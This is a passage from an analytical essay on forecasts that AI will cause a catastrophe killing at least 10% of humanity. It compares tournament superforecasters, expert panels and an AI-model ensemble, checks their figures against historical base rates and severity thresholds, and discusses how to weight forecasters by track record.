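Forecasters can combine base rates with other evidence, so their estimates are a natural comparison. The table gives their median probabilities that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity. The 2022 figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast long-term risks and tried to persuade each other. The recent figures come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

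| Forecasters | Date | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Expert panel | May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Ensemble of four AI models | September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts in 2026 gave lower figures for 2050 and 2100 than the experts in 2022 did, but they were different people answering a somewhat different question, so this isn't good evidence that experts have become less worried. The AI models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

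The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also reports the panel's forecasts, from the same survey, for catastrophes of this size from any cause, which were 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Steinhardt's historical rate of 0.2% a year implies about 4.7% and 14%. The experts' totals are close to or below the historical base rate, even though they attribute about half of the risk to AI, which has never caused such a catastrophe. They must therefore expect wars, famines and epidemics to be less deadly than in the past.

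Narayanan and Kapoor report that the tournament's median estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 were 3% from AI experts and 0.38% from superforecasters. We can translate these into weights on Freitas-Groff's two main classes, ignoring the difference in dates. A mixture of the two matches the experts' estimate if the species class, which compares AI with a new species, gets 45% of the weight, and the superforecasters' estimate if it gets about 6%.

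Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. No mixture of the five classes' arithmetic means can exceed 6.69%, even over 50 years, so such a forecast has to rest on arguments about how AI systems work, or on a few of the most extreme cases in the species class. Harford is sceptical of such figures and suggests that people make them up.

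Definitions also explain some of the variation. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a catastrophe in that survey meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The much lower estimate of 0.3% by 2030 uses a far higher threshold, the death of 10% of humanity, which is more than 800 million people. Before averaging such figures, a forecaster would have to convert them to a common threshold, which requires an assumption about how quickly risk falls with severity.

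#### Weighting the forecasters instead

If we can't learn weights for the reference classes, we might try weighting forecasters by their track records instead. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts performed about equally well, which gives no reason to depart from equal weights. The equally weighted average of the two groups' median probabilities of AI extinction is 1.7%, and the geometric mean is 1.1%. The averaging rule matters much less here than it did for the classes because the two medians are only a factor of eight apart.

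Adding forecasters may not provide much independent evidence. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and the use of nuclear weapons. Forecasters may therefore differ partly in a general tendency to expect disasters, which 38 near-term questions don't necessarily test.

AI forecasters raise the same difficulty. They can answer thousands of questions, so their weights on ordinary topics could soon be very precise, but extinction is very unlike those topics. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Scott Alexander writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, and that researchers still need to find out how this success declines on less traditional ones.
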